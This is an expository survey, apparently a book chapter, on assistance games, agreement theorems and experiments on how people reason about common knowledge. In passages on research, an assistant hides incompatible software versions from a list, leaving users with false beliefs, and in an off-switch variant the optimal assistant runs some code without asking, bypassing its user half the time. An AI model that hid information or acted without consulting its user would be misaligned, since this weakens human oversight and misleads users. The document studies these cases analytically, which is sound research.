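In all of these games, the human sees everything the robot sees. But a coding assistant may read hundreds of files that its user never opens. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies games in which each player receives its own observations of the state. The human can't calculate the AI's beliefs from a common history, because those beliefs depend on things the human hasn't seen. The reduction to a planner with the AI's beliefs therefore no longer works, and finding the best pair of strategies is much harder in general.

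Emmons and colleagues showed that a human who knows the game and the AI's *policy*, which is its rule for choosing actions, can form accurate probabilities about the state of the world. If the AI changes its policy between games, the human also needs to know the initial policy and how the AI updates it. Accurate probabilities over the possible policies are enough in both cases.

In one of their examples, a user asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, a software package. Only some versions work with the user's other software, and only the AI knows which. The AI can't send a message, but it can remove versions from the list, and its best policy is to hide every incompatible one. A user who knows this policy learns which versions are compatible. A user who doesn't know it still installs a version that works, so cooperation here doesn't require the user to understand what the AI is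 doing. However, that user may have false beliefs about which versions exist.

If the AI can send unlimited messages without penalty, at least one optimal pair of strategies involves no hiding. Emmons and colleagues don't think this solves the problem in practice, because messages take time to read and the human and the AI may misunderstand each other.

Private information also affects whether an AI should let the human overrule it. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide. Because the human is rational and knows at least as much as the robot, waiting is never worse than acting. Garber and colleagues dropped the assumption that the human knows at least as much as the robot.

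In their main example, a user wants to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether its code is the legacy or the modern kind. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Version 1.0** | 3 | −5 |
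| **Version 2.0** | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user learns nothing from being asked. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so the user refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2, so the user agrees. The expected payoff is 1. In the best joint strategy, the assistant asks only about modern code and runs legacy code without asking, so it bypasses the user half of the time. This raises the expected payoff to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

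The user can now infer from being asked that the code is modern. In this game the user would make the same choices without that inference, but a small change to the payoffs makes it essential. Suppose that running legacy code on version 1.0 is worth 6 instead of 3. A user on version 1.0 who doesn't make the inference then expects 0.5 from running the code and agrees, and the modern code crashes the computer. The expected payoff is 2.5 with the inference and 1.25 without it. Garber and colleagues consider such users realistic, citing experiments in which people often reason only one or two levels deep.

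This game keeps the shared payoff, the prior and the structure as common knowledge, and removes only the assumption that the human sees what the AI sees. Giving the human more information doesn't always make the AI defer more. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, letting the user see the full version number instead of only the first digit raises the expected payoff from 1 to 4/3, but the assistant then asks about one kind of code instead of both.

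Full communication works better, because if either player can tell the other everything it has observed, the other can make the decision alone. In the original example, the assistant can report the type of code in one line of a log that the user reads. The user can then make every decision, and the expected payoff rises from 1.75 to 2.

### Larger games and games without a known prior

The cooking games have a handful of possible goals, while the assistance game in *AssistanceZero* (2025), set in a Minecraft-like building environment, has about 10⁴⁰⁰. The game still draws the goal from a predefined distribution, as in the 2016 definition. But nobody could track a separate probability for each goal, so a human player could have at most a rough idea of what the AI believes.

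Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues do not assume a known prior in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026). In their model, a human and an assistant play the same game many times. What the human wants can change from round to round, in a sequence that is fixed before play begins and need not follow any known distribution. In each round, the assistant sees the human's action, responds, and then sees the reward. It needs to know only its own possible actions and the rewards it has received.

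Their algorithm for the human uses the goals so far to plan a good pair of strategies, then plays the human's half. It doesn't calculate what the assistant believes. It rarely changes its plan, so the assistant has time to learn the best response to each human action by trial and error. After enough rounds, the pair's average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher share unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

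The human and the assistant learn faster if they agree on a code before the first round. The code assigns an assistant strategy to each of several sequences of human actions, so the human can announce a new plan instead of waiting for the assistant to discover it. After T rounds, the average shortfall from the 63% benchmark is roughly proportional to 1/√T with the code and 1/T^(1/4) without it. Ignoring constants and logarithms, cutting the shortfall to a tenth of its initial size takes about 100 rounds with the code and 10,000 without it. Whether any method can match the faster rate without prior agreement is an open question.

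These results replace common knowledge of the prior with assumptions that are also hard to meet. The assistant must see the true reward after every round, whereas real users often don't say whether an answer helped. The human must run an elaborate planning algorithm, which a person is unlikely to do. The assistant also has no private information, so the results don't yet cover an assistant that has read files its user hasn't seen.

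## Models in which a human and an AI exchange estimates until they agree

An assistant that has read files its user hasn't seen will often judge a question differently from the user. The two may not have time to share everything they know, but they can repeatedly exchange estimates and revise them. Aumann's 1976 paper on common knowledge also proves that if two people start with the same prior and their current estimates are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal.

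### Aumann's agreement theorem

If two people have a common prior, and their estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge, then the estimates are equal. Aumann published this result "with some diffidence" because the proof is trivial once the terms are defined.

Aumann's smallest example has four states, which can represent four equally likely causes of a program crash, a, b, c and d. Causes a and d are faults in the database. The user has run a check that shows whether the cause is one of a and b or one of c and d. The assistant has run a check that detects only d. Which checks they have run is common knowledge, but the results are not. The true cause is a.

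The user knows that the cause is a or b, so the user's estimate of the probability of a database fault is 1/2. The assistant has ruled out only d, so its estimate is 1/3. Each can work out the other's estimate, but their disagreement doesn't contradict the theorem, because the assistant's estimate isn't common knowledge. The assistant can't rule out c. If the cause were c, the user couldn't rule out d, and if the cause were d, the assistant would be certain of a database fault. So the assistant doesn't know that the user knows its estimate.

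The proof averages each party's estimate over the reachable states. If the user's estimate is common knowledge, it has the same value q in every reachable state. These states consist of whole groups from the user's information partition. Database faults account for a share q of the probability in each group, so they account for a share q of the reachable states' total probability. By the same reasoning, if the assistant's estimate is common knowledge and equals r, database faults account for a share r of that total. With a common prior, the two shares are the same, so q = r.

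In the example, all four states are reachable, and half of them are database faults. The user's estimate is 1/2 in both of their groups. The assistant's estimate is 1/3 in one group, which has probability 3/4, and 1 in the other, which has probability 1/4, so it also averages 1/2. If the assistant's estimate were the same in both groups, it would have to be 1/2.

### Announcing estimates in turn

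Suppose the user and the assistant now take turns to announce their current estimates.

| Announcement | Cause it rules out | Causes left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User: 1/2 | none | a, b, c, d |
| Assistant: 1/3 | d | a, b, c |
| User: 1/2 | c | a, b |
| Assistant: 1/2 | none | a, b |

The user's first announcement gives the assistant no information, because the user would have said 1/2 whatever the cause. The assistant would have said 1 if the cause were d, so its estimate of 1/3 rules out d. A user who had narrowed the cause to c or d would then know it was c and announce 0. The user instead repeats 1/2, which rules out c, so the assistant changes its estimate to 1/2.

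The two parties reach agreement through the growing transcript of their announcements. Both knew from the start that the cause wasn't d, just as the diners at the barbecue knew that somebody was messy. The assistant's announcement made this common knowledge, and the user's next announcement was informative only because of that. Each entry in the transcript rules out states for both parties, and its meaning depends on the entries before it. If the assistant lost the record of its own announcement, it would learn no more from the user's second 1/2 than from the first, and would stay at 1/3.

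Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that this process always ends in agreement if the information partitions are finite. The announcements can rule out only finitely many states. Once neither party's announcement would rule out any more, both estimates are common knowledge and, by Aumann's theorem, equal. Announcements can rule out states without changing either estimate, though. For any number n, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis constructed a case in which both parties repeat the same conflicting estimates for n − 1 steps and then agree.

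Estimates can also be hard to interpret. In another of Aumann's examples, two people initially treat every possible bias of a coin as equally likely. Each tosses it once, and one gets heads and the other tails. Their probabilities of heads on the next toss are now 2/3 and 1/3. When they announce these numbers, both infer that there was one head and one tail, and move to 1/2. But someone who tossed four times and got three heads would also announce 2/3. If neither knows how often the other tossed, they can't tell how much weight to give the other's number, and they may need several more announcements before they agree.

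### How many messages agreement takes

*The Complexity of Agreement* (Scott Aaronson, 2005) proves that two people with a common prior need only on the order of 1/(δε²) messages to come within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = δ = 0.1, this is about 1,000 messages, ignoring constant factors. Aaronson had expected that the conversation could be absurdly long, and that this would explain why honest, rational people disagree.

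The bound doesn't depend on how much the two people know. It also holds if each message is a two-bit summary of an estimate instead of an exact number. By contrast, two people who each hold n bits have to exchange a number of bits proportional to n to approximate a typical function of all the bits.

The number of messages doesn't measure the work of composing and interpreting them. If a state of the world consists of n bits, there are 2ⁿ states, and each party needs a probability for every one of them, updated after every message. Aaronson found a procedure that avoids this by sampling states at random and adding a little noise to the messages to hide sampling errors. Its running time doesn't grow with n, but it is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which is a billion when ε = δ = 0.1. Aaronson acknowledged that the procedure was "still not practical".

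### Replacing ideal reasoners with checkable conditions

In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024) got similar bounds without assuming a common prior or ideal reasoning. In their model, a doctor and an AI see a new case each day. They take turns predicting the outcome until their predictions are within ε of each other, and then they see the outcome. Both can consult a transcript of all earlier conversations and outcomes.

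The main condition is *conversation calibration*. Among conversations that reach a given round, the outcome must occur in 80% of those in which the AI has just said 60% and the doctor answers 80%. The same must hold for every other pair of numbers, and for the AI's answers to the doctor. The full definition allows small errors and groups the other party's predictions into ranges. An ideal reasoner with a correct prior would be right on average given the whole conversation. Conversation calibration requires this only given the last two numbers, so anyone with the transcript can check it.

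Calibration leads to agreement because every large disagreement improves accuracy. In the cases above, the average squared error is 0.20 for a prediction of 60% and 0.16 for a prediction of 80%. The improvement, 0.04, is the square of the gap between the predictions. If more than a fraction δ of conversations are still going after a round, the average error over all days has fallen by at least about ε²δ in that round. The error starts at 1 or less and can't go below 0, so this can happen in at most about 1/(ε²δ) rounds.

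The table gives the resulting limits on the number of rounds, which hold on all but a fraction δ of days if there are enough days.

| What the parties exchange | Maximum rounds | If ε = δ = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One probability | 1/(ε²δ) | 1,000 |
| d separate estimates | d/(ε²δ) | 1,000 × d |
| A recommended action | 1/(εδ) | 100 |

In the last row, the doctor only has to name a treatment, and the two parties agree when each considers the other's choice within ε of the best. The calibration condition applies to the predictions behind the recommendations. When the number of days is finite, 2/(ε²δ) rounds are enough to agree on a single probability.

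Collina and colleagues also showed how to convert any predictive model into one that approximately meets the condition, whatever the human does. For a single probability, guaranteeing the 2/(ε²δ) limit takes on the order of 1/(ε⁶δ³) days, or a billion for ε = δ = 0.1. This is a worst-case figure, but no doctor will see a billion cases, so the theorem guarantees little about one person's experience with one assistant. It improves on Aumann's theorem by not requiring either party to know what the other can observe or how the other reasons.

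### Agreement without a common prior

The common prior is the most controversial assumption in Aumann's theorem. The economist John Harsanyi had argued that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aaronson added that whatever made two people's priors differ, they had the same prior before it influenced them. This argument is hard to apply to a person and a language model, since they never had the same beliefs.

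Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, lets each agent start from its own prior. N agents, some human and some AI, have to agree on M objectives, such as how helpful or how harmless an answer is. Each objective gives a score between 0 and 1 to each of up to D states. All the agents' expected scores must come within ε of one another on every objective, with total failure probability δ. Ideal reasoners can always do this using a number of messages on the order of

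MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²).

The first term comes from finding a common prior. As long as the agents disagree, about N messages are enough for at least one of them to rule something out and refine its partition. Each of the N agents can do this fewer than D times, so this stage takes at most about N²D messages per objective. By then, the agents' beliefs are compatible with some common prior. They adopt it and continue with Aaronson's method, which accounts for the second term.

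Nayebi's most general lower bound states that in some cases, every method needs at least on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits. The example behind this bound already has a common prior, according to an earlier version, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), so the cost doesn't come from different starting beliefs. A stronger bound,

MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)),

covers methods that first construct a common prior in a standard way and in which no single bit of a message is very strong evidence. Here ν measures the distance between the agents' priors. D can be enormous, since 50 yes-or-no facts give about 10¹⁵ states.

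Going from one objective to 100 multiplies the lower bounds by 100 and the second term of the upper bound by a million. Nayebi concludes that aligning AI with "all human values" is intractable, and that people should agree on a small set of objectives instead. This follows if the number of objectives is astronomical, for example one for every state, but not if the list is merely long. With two agents, a million objectives and ε = 0.1, the general lower bound is about 13 million bits, ignoring constants, or roughly 1.6 megabytes. The lower bounds also describe the hardest cases, and real objectives may overlap enough that agreeing on one helps with the next.

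In an online discussion of *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility*, a post that summarizes the result, one participant argued that training a model on large amounts of text can't avoid the bound, because it applies wherever the bits come from. Another replied that 30 trillion tokens of text already contain about 10¹⁵ bits, and that some bits are much easier to obtain than others. Both are right, but the reply matters more in practice, because the bound covers only the number of bits, not how hard they are to obtain.

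Computation is a more serious obstacle. For agents that have to estimate by sampling, Nayebi's upper bound on running time is exponential in D. If the agents must also be roughly indistinguishable from ideal reasoners, the bound exceeds the number of atoms in the universe even with two agents, a common prior, one objective and ε = δ = 1/2. The model does not require a common prior, but it does assume that all the agents' information partitions are common knowledge, so a user would have to know what the assistant could learn about every objective.

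### Consulting several AIs that compete

All of these models assume that both parties report their estimates honestly. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) studies AIs that may have other aims. A user, Alice, talks privately with several AIs, then chooses an action. The AIs have information she lacks, and each AI's provider wants to influence her choice.

Some weighted average of the providers' payoffs, plus a constant, must be within ε of Alice's payoff for every action and every state of the world. Suppose Alice is a doctor, and each AI's payoff is higher when patients are treated well and when she prescribes drugs from the company that sponsors it. Each company's gain from a prescription is its competitors' loss, so the biases cancel in the average.

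Suppose also that a perfectly aligned AI could tell Alice enough to identify her best action. Then in every Nash equilibrium among the providers, her expected payoff is at most 2ε below what she would get with such an AI. Any one provider could switch to telling her everything useful, and she would then choose her best action no matter which provider switched. In equilibrium, no provider gains by switching, so the weighted average of their payoffs is at least as high as it would be after a switch. That average tracks Alice's payoff to within ε both in equilibrium and after a switch, so the two errors add up to at most 2ε.

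The result requires Alice to share a prior with the AIs and to see each AI's *conversation rule*, which specifies how it would continue any conversation, before she decides how to talk to it. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* compares this to knowing which product one is using and how it has responded in the past, but such experience gives a user only a rough impression of an AI, which is much less than its full rule. Because the conversations are private, there is no transcript that all the AIs can read, and Alice's knowledge of the rules replaces the shared record used in the other models.

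In a more realistic variant, Alice tests the AIs and then uses only the best one. She only needs to know how well she would do on average with each AI, and the result no longer requires that an aligned AI could identify her best action.

The paper also tests whether averages of AI preferences come close to human ones. In survey data, a weighted combination of language models' answers matched individual people's opinions better than any single model did across a wide range of questions. This supports the assumption about balanced aims, but it isn't evidence that users know the conversation rules.

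### Agreement that is wrong or uninformative

Two parties can agree on an estimate that is much worse than the one they would reach by pooling their information. Suppose each half of a program independently uses either the old or the new data format, with equal probability, and the halves work together only if the formats match. The user knows the format of one half and the assistant knows the other. Both give a probability of 1/2 that the halves match. These estimates are equal and common knowledge, so the exchange ends, even though either party could have settled the question by telling the other which format their half uses.

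Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that a randomly chosen prior almost never produces such a case. If each half had the new format with probability 0.51, a user with the new format would announce 0.51 and a user with the old format 0.49, so the assistant could work out the user's format. But if the user and the assistant both round to the nearest tenth, they say 0.5 and learn nothing, so such cases are much less rare for people than in the theorem.

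Calibration doesn't solve this problem. Two parties who always say 1/2 in the format example are perfectly calibrated, because the halves match half of the time. Collina and colleagues' theorem guarantees that the final predictions are at least about as accurate as either party's first ones, and that longer conversations bring larger improvements. Guaranteeing that the parties use all the available information requires a further assumption, such as *information substitutes*, which means roughly that one party's information is less useful once the other's is known. This assumption fails in the format example, because each party's information is useless without the other's.

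*Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) suggests how restrictive such assumptions are. In the version it considers, the parties announce the action they think best. The payoff from agreement can then shrink exponentially as the task requires more communication, so exchanging estimates is least reliable when the user and the assistant have the most to tell each other. The paper also finds that earlier assumptions that guaranteed accuracy imply that the task needs only a constant amount of communication.

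Agreement among several AIs can also be weak evidence if their errors are correlated. *TRACE* (2026), which proposes a format for auditing AI agents' reasoning, uses a standard approximation in which a majority vote among n models whose errors have an average correlation of ρ provides about as much evidence as a vote among n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent models. Five models with a correlation of 0.5 provide about as much evidence as 1.7 independent ones. *TRACE* therefore recommends giving little weight to the agreement and looking for evidence in the record of the models' reasons and how their estimates changed.

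### What people report and infer

Aaronson pointed out how little these conversations resemble real ones. Suppose Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice replies with 90%. If both are ideal reasoners with a common prior, Alice should expect Bob's new estimate to be 90% on average, because it will take into account everything her number implies along with his own information, and she has no reason to think his information will move it in one direction rather than the other. Most people in her position would expect him to move to perhaps 10% or 15%.

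Aumann thought persistent disagreement between people who respect each other might be evidence against common priors. He added that it wasn't conclusive, because each person might suspect the other of systematic errors in judging probabilities.

If a person misses an implication, the result can be worse than slow agreement. In the crash example, suppose the true cause is c. The user announces 1/2 and the assistant announces 1/3, from which the user should infer that the cause is c. If the user misses this and repeats 1/2, an assistant that expects ideal reasoning will conclude that the cause is *not* c. It moves to 1/2, and the two agree that there is an even chance of a database fault when there is none. Like Milli and Dragan's pedagogic robot with a literal human, the assistant reads too much into the person's action.

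Conversation calibration can expose this error. Over many such crashes, the user would say 1/2 after hearing 1/3, but the database would be at fault only a third of the time. The agreement theorem, however, assumes that the human doesn't make such errors, so it guarantees nothing about people who do. If the parties exchange only recommended actions, the record doesn't contain the human's predictions, so the assistant can't check directly whether those predictions are calibrated.

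Part of the result holds even if the human is badly calibrated. The converted AI model is approximately calibrated whoever the human is, so each of its predictions is, on average, at least about as accurate as the human prediction it answers. The two may never agree, but a user who needs a single prediction can take the model's latest one. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) presents a method that also controls only the AI's side of the conversation. Users set rules for the collaboration, and an algorithm enforces them over a series of conversations by controlling which sets of possible answers the AI shows.

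## Experiments on how people reason about what others know

A user who misses one implication can mislead an assistant that assumes users reason perfectly. Psychologists and economists have tested how many steps people take when reasoning about what others know, and whether people can tell common knowledge from something that everyone merely knows.

### Public and private messages

In *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014) had participants choose between working alone for a guaranteed profit and working with a partner for a higher one, which they got only if the partner also chose to work together. The partners in the story were a butcher and a baker, according to the Harvard Gazette (2015). Working together was the risky choice, like moving in the data-format example.

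The experimenters varied how the two participants learned about the payoffs. With private knowledge, each found out separately; with mutual knowledge, a messenger told both; and with common knowledge, a loudspeaker broadcast the payoffs to everyone. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*, about 10% of participants tried to work together with private knowledge (Thomas has put it at 15%), and just under half did with mutual knowledge. More people tried with the loudspeaker than with either of the other methods.

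The low rate with private knowledge is easy to explain, because a butcher who doesn't know whether the baker has heard has little reason to take the risk. The difference between the messenger and the loudspeaker needs another explanation, since both partners knew the payoffs in both cases. But it doesn't prove that anyone was thinking about an endless chain of who knows what. A messenger leaves more doubt about what the partner will do, so a participant who only wanted a high enough chance of a match would also be more willing to take the risk after a loudspeaker announcement.

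In *Common knowledge, coordination, and strategic mentalizing in human social life*, De Freitas, Thomas and colleagues (2019) reviewed this research and concluded that people are highly sensitive to whether knowledge is common. Pinker (2025) goes further in *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows*, writing that it is "almost as if we had a sense organ" for common knowledge. He thinks people rarely work through the chain of who knows what others know, and instead have a simple intuition that something is "out there" for all to see.

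One of his examples comes from Gil Diesendruck and Lori Markson's experiment with three-year-olds. Children who had learned that a dumpling press was called a "mef" assumed that a stranger would know the word too. Children who had learned a fact about an object, such as that the speaker's cat liked to play with it, didn't assume that a stranger would know the fact. They treated words as public, rather than thinking that everyone knew what they knew.

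### How deep people think public knowledge goes

People might respond to a loudspeaker without thinking about anyone's mind, just as corals release their eggs and sperm together at the full moon without having beliefs about one another. In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) therefore asked people directly what the characters in a story believed about each other's beliefs.

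Sixty participants read three stories, each with a different kind of information. In one story, Edward sees a car crash in front of his garden. In the public version, his neighbour Sally is standing beside him. In another version, Sally hears about the crash from her roommate, who adds that Edward saw it, but Edward doesn't know that she has heard. Participants rated how certain they were that Edward was thinking, for example, "Sally knows I'm aware of the car crash". The longest such thought had six layers of knowledge about knowledge.

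In the public versions, the average rating was 87.7 out of 100 for the event itself and 76.2, 74.1 and 72.5 for thoughts with two, four and six layers. Ratings hardly fell between two and six layers, as one would expect if people think a public event justifies all the layers at once. In the other versions, ratings were much lower wherever the story didn't justify the belief.

The participants then saw a sentence with 18 layers, which nobody could be expected to follow, and chose which of three commentators they agreed with. The first thought the two characters had the knowledge no matter how many layers were added, the second thought they lacked it, and the third thought there was no way to tell. In the public versions, 63.3% agreed with the first commentator, compared with 23.3% when only one character knew about the other. A second study used cartoons of two security guards who see a student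 spill coffee in a library. Of the 57 participants, 89.5% agreed with the first commentator when the guards stood in the open, compared with 17.5% when bookshelves hid the guards from each other.

The 17.5% is an error, because neither hidden guard has any reason to think the other saw the spill. The ratings show the same tendency. They should have been at the bottom of the scale for every layered belief of a hidden guard, but they averaged between 30 and 36. Some of this may be because people avoid the ends of a scale. However, De Freitas and colleagues admit that two of the three researchers made a similar error when designing the second study. They credited the characters with one layer of belief too many, and so left out a question they needed until Huang noticed.

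In these small studies, participants judged fictional characters and had no money at stake. The studies are good evidence that people can recognise a public event and draw the right conclusion from it. They are weaker evidence on whether people notice that knowledge isn't common when they are in the situation themselves.

### The Canteen Dilemma

Thomas Bolander, Robin Engelhardt and Thomas Nicolet tested this with a game in which nobody announces anything. In their Canteen Dilemma, two colleagues arrive at work by bus, ten minutes apart, between 8:10 and 9:10. Each knows only their own arrival time. If both arrive before 9:00, they want to meet in the canteen for coffee. If either arrives at 9:00 or later, both should go straight to their offices. Without communicating, each chooses the canteen or the office, then states how certain they are that the other made the same choice.

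Online participants started with $10 and lost some of it in every round. The loss depended on what the pair did and on the player's stated certainty, which ranged over five steps from 50% to 99%:

| What happens | Loss at 50% certainty | Loss at 99% certainty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both go to the canteen before 9:00 | $0.69 | $0.01 |
| Both go to their offices | $1.39 | $0.02 |
| They split up, or someone goes to the canteen at 9:00 or later | $1.39 | $9.21 |

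Always going to the office is the only strategy that rules out a mismatch. Suppose players go to the canteen when they arrive at 8:30. A colleague may have arrived at 8:40, so to be sure of a match, players must also go to the canteen when they arrive at 8:40. Their colleague may then have arrived at 8:50, so they must also go at 8:50, and by the same reasoning at 9:00, which the rules forbid. The argument works from any starting time and has the same structure as the induction in the e-mail game. Two players who always choose the office and say they are 99% certain lose two cents a round and keep $9.80 after ten rounds.

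None of the 802 participants did this well. The 680 who played online kept an average of $2.36, and only 46 of their 340 pairs got through all ten rounds with money left. Participants who arrived at 8:40 chose the canteen about 90% of the time, and those who arrived at 8:50 chose it about half the time. When one member of a pair arrived at 8:50, the two ended up in different places almost half the time.

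Experience didn't help much. Choices at 8:50 stayed near 50% from the first round to the last, and players never converged on the safe strategy. After a mismatch, people were somewhat less certain around the critical times, but they mostly kept making the same choices. The other 122 participants, students on artificial intelligence courses in Denmark, played up to 30 rounds. They lost less per round but showed much the same pattern.

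After the game, the experimenters asked participants to imagine that they could have agreed with their colleague beforehand on a time when it was safe to go to the canteen. About three quarters gave a time from 8:30 to 8:50. Fewer than 4% correctly answered that there is no such time. The experimenters also asked whether, for someone arriving at 8:10, it was common knowledge that both had arrived before 9:00, and 89% wrongly said yes. The colleague may have arrived at 8:20, in which case the colleague can't rule out 8:30, and so on, reaching 9:00 in five steps.

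Online players couldn't be sure that their partner had read the same rules or was even human, so in a further experiment the researchers read the rules aloud and showed them on a projector to 12 students. These students played a version with numbered cards and coloured stones, in which they lost everything they had won so far if there was a mismatch. The results were similar, although only about 20% took the risk in the position corresponding to 8:50. One student said there was no risk with cards from two to five.

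### Mistakes and sensible replies

The safe strategy is safe only if the colleague follows it too. If a player arrives early in the morning, when the colleague has a 90% chance of going to the canteen, choosing the office with 99% certainty has an expected loss of about $8.29 in a single round. A player who understood the whole argument but doubted that the colleague did would have been foolish to act on it.

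The scoring rule determines the best reply to how people actually played. If a player picks the best certainty level for each option, the canteen has the smaller expected loss whenever the colleague has more than about a 28% chance of going there. For a player who arrives at 8:50, the colleague is equally likely to have arrived at 8:40, when about 90% went to the canteen, or at 9:00, when hardly anyone did. The colleague therefore has about a 45% chance of going to the canteen, compared with about 70% if the player arrives at 8:40. So the canteen was the better choice even at 8:50, and people who went there weren't necessarily making a mistake.

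Overstating certainty increased players' expected losses. At 8:50, a player who went to the canteen could expect to lose about $1.07 after stating 50% certainty and $5.07 after stating 99%. If both players always went to the canteen before 9:00 and stated the best certainty level each time, they would lose an average of about $0.41 a round, whereas the online participants lost $1.59. Bolander and his co-authors considered whether people were deliberately choosing at random at 8:50, which would fit the even split, but pointed out that such people should have reported much lower certainty.

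The answers to the question about agreeing beforehand are the best evidence that people misunderstood the game. A prior agreement removes any doubt about what the colleague will do, yet almost everyone still thought that some time was safe. The 89% figure is weaker evidence because, as Pinker notes, "common knowledge" in ordinary English means something that many or most people know, and in that sense "yes" is a reasonable answer.

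Common p-belief explains why early arrivals felt safer than they were. However early the two colleagues arrive, it is never common p-belief, for any p above 1/2, that both came before 9:00. The reason is the same as with endless confirmations in the e-mail game, except that the doubt is about whether a colleague came ten minutes later, rather than whether a message was lost. Someone arriving at 8:10 is certain that both are in time and that the colleague is certain of it too, but the level of common p-belief is the same as it would be at 8:50.

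### Whether the two sets of experiments conflict

Thomas and colleagues found that people hold back when they have only mutual knowledge, but players in the Canteen Dilemma went ahead with confidence in the same situation. Bolander and his co-authors' explanation is that the earlier experiments told participants what they and their partner knew, while players in the Canteen Dilemma had to work it out from a bus timetable. People may be good at acting on the difference between mutual and common knowledge once it is pointed out, but bad at noticing it themselves.

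This seems right, and the stories about Edward and Sally support it. In those stories, most people correctly denied that hidden guards had deep knowledge of each other's knowledge, but a bookshelf between two people is an obvious obstacle, whereas nothing in the canteen game draws attention to the point where the chain breaks. The results are therefore compatible, but they limit the claim that people have something like a sense organ for common knowledge, because people can detect a public event without being able to detect that one is missing.

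Payoffs may also explain some of the difference. Butchers and bakers could fall back on a guaranteed profit, whereas a canteen player who chose the office could still lose nearly everything if the colleague didn't. A better test would keep the payoffs the same and vary only whether the experimenter states explicitly who knows what.

### Limited steps of reasoning

Economists often describe limited reasoning with *level-k* models. The standard example is a guessing game in which a large group of people each choose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. Level-0 players pick at random, so their average is 50. A level-1 player expects everyone else to be at level 0 and chooses two thirds of 50, or about 33. A level-2 player expects everyone else to be at level 1 and chooses 22, and a level-3 player chooses 15. The only equilibrium is for everyone to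 choose 0. To reach it by this reasoning, a player has to continue through infinitely many levels and expect everyone else to do the same. Milli and Dragan's literal and pedagogic players form a similar hierarchy, because each is defined by a reply to the one below.

In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) credit experiments by the economist Rosemarie Nagel (1995) and others with showing that people don't play the equilibrium in guessing games because they reason through only a limited number of steps.

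In a *cognitive hierarchy* model, a player expects the others to be a mixture of all the lower levels. If a two-step player thinks half of the others are at level 0 and half at level 1, the player expects an average of about 42 and chooses 28 instead of 22.

A guess of 22 doesn't show whether the player could have reasoned further, because someone who sees the whole argument but expects the others to choose 33 will also guess 22. The Canteen Dilemma has the same ambiguity. Suppose a level-0 player goes to the canteen whenever they personally arrive before 9:00, and each further step of caution moves the last acceptable time ten minutes earlier. Then about half of the choices reflect no steps, 40% reflect one and 10% reflect two or more. Only the question about a prior agreement shows that most players really had stopped after a few steps.

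### Models that drop common belief in rationality

Level-k models assume a fixed hierarchy of beliefs. Shi and Naumov (2024), in *Uncommon Belief in Rationality*, allow any pattern of beliefs about who is rational. They represent the pattern as a graph, with an arrow from one player to another if the first believes the second is rational.

In their example, two adults and a child each choose a whole number from 1 to 10, and each aims for two thirds of the average of the *other* two numbers. Whoever gets closest to their own target wins. Suppose first that all three are rational and that this is common belief:

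1. Nobody's target can be above 6⅔, so a rational player chooses 7 or less.
2. Each believes that the others have worked this out, so targets are at most 4⅔ and choices are at most 5.
3. With the others at 5 or less, choices are at most 3.
4. With the others at 3 or less, choices are at most 2.
5. With the others at 2 or less, everyone chooses 1.

If the adults think the child is too young to be rational, they have to allow for the child choosing 10. The same procedure then stops much earlier, as the table shows.

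| Beliefs about the child | Adults choose | Child chooses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three are rational, and this is common belief | 1 | 1 |
| The child isn't rational, and the adults know it | 1 to 5 | 1 to 10 |
| The child is rational, the adults think otherwise, and the child knows that they do | 1 to 5 | 1 to 3 |
| The child is rational, the adults think otherwise, and the child doesn't realise | 1 to 5 | 1 |

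In the last case, the child reasons correctly but overestimates what the adults believe, and can lose as a result. Suppose the adults choose 3 and 5. The child's target is then 2⅔, so a choice of 1 misses it by 1⅔. The adult who chose 3 has a target of 2, misses it by 1 and wins. If the child had chosen 3, it would have tied with that adult.

Shi and Naumov also give an efficient method for reducing any such graph to its smallest equivalent form. Their model shows a player which choices to rule out, but it often leaves several, and they haven't tested it on people. It also requires someone to specify who believes what about whom, which the Canteen Dilemma suggests people find hard to work out.

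Bai and Zhong (2026), in *Beyond Common Knowledge*, give each player a weight for every depth of reasoning the opponent might use. They apply this to a Chinese story in which the general Cao Cao flees from an enemy and must choose between the Huarong path and the main road. He sees smoke on the Huarong path, which could be a sign of an ambush or a bluff. He wins 1 if he avoids the ambush and loses 1 if he doesn't. If P is the probability he gives to an ambush at Huarong, and he takes each road with the probability that he thinks it is safe, his expected payoff is (2P − 1)². This is 0 when P is one half, as in the game's Nash equilibrium, and positive otherwise.

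They call the difference a "belief rent", but it is calculated from Cao's own beliefs, so it measures how well he *thinks* he will do. The game is zero-sum, so if both generals expect a positive payoff, at least one of them is wrong. In the novel, Cao is sure the smoke is a bluff, takes the Huarong path and walks into the ambush. His belief rent is 1, but his payoff is −1. The model is convenient for describing play without common knowledge, but it is not evidence that such play succeeds.

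### Guessing games with language models

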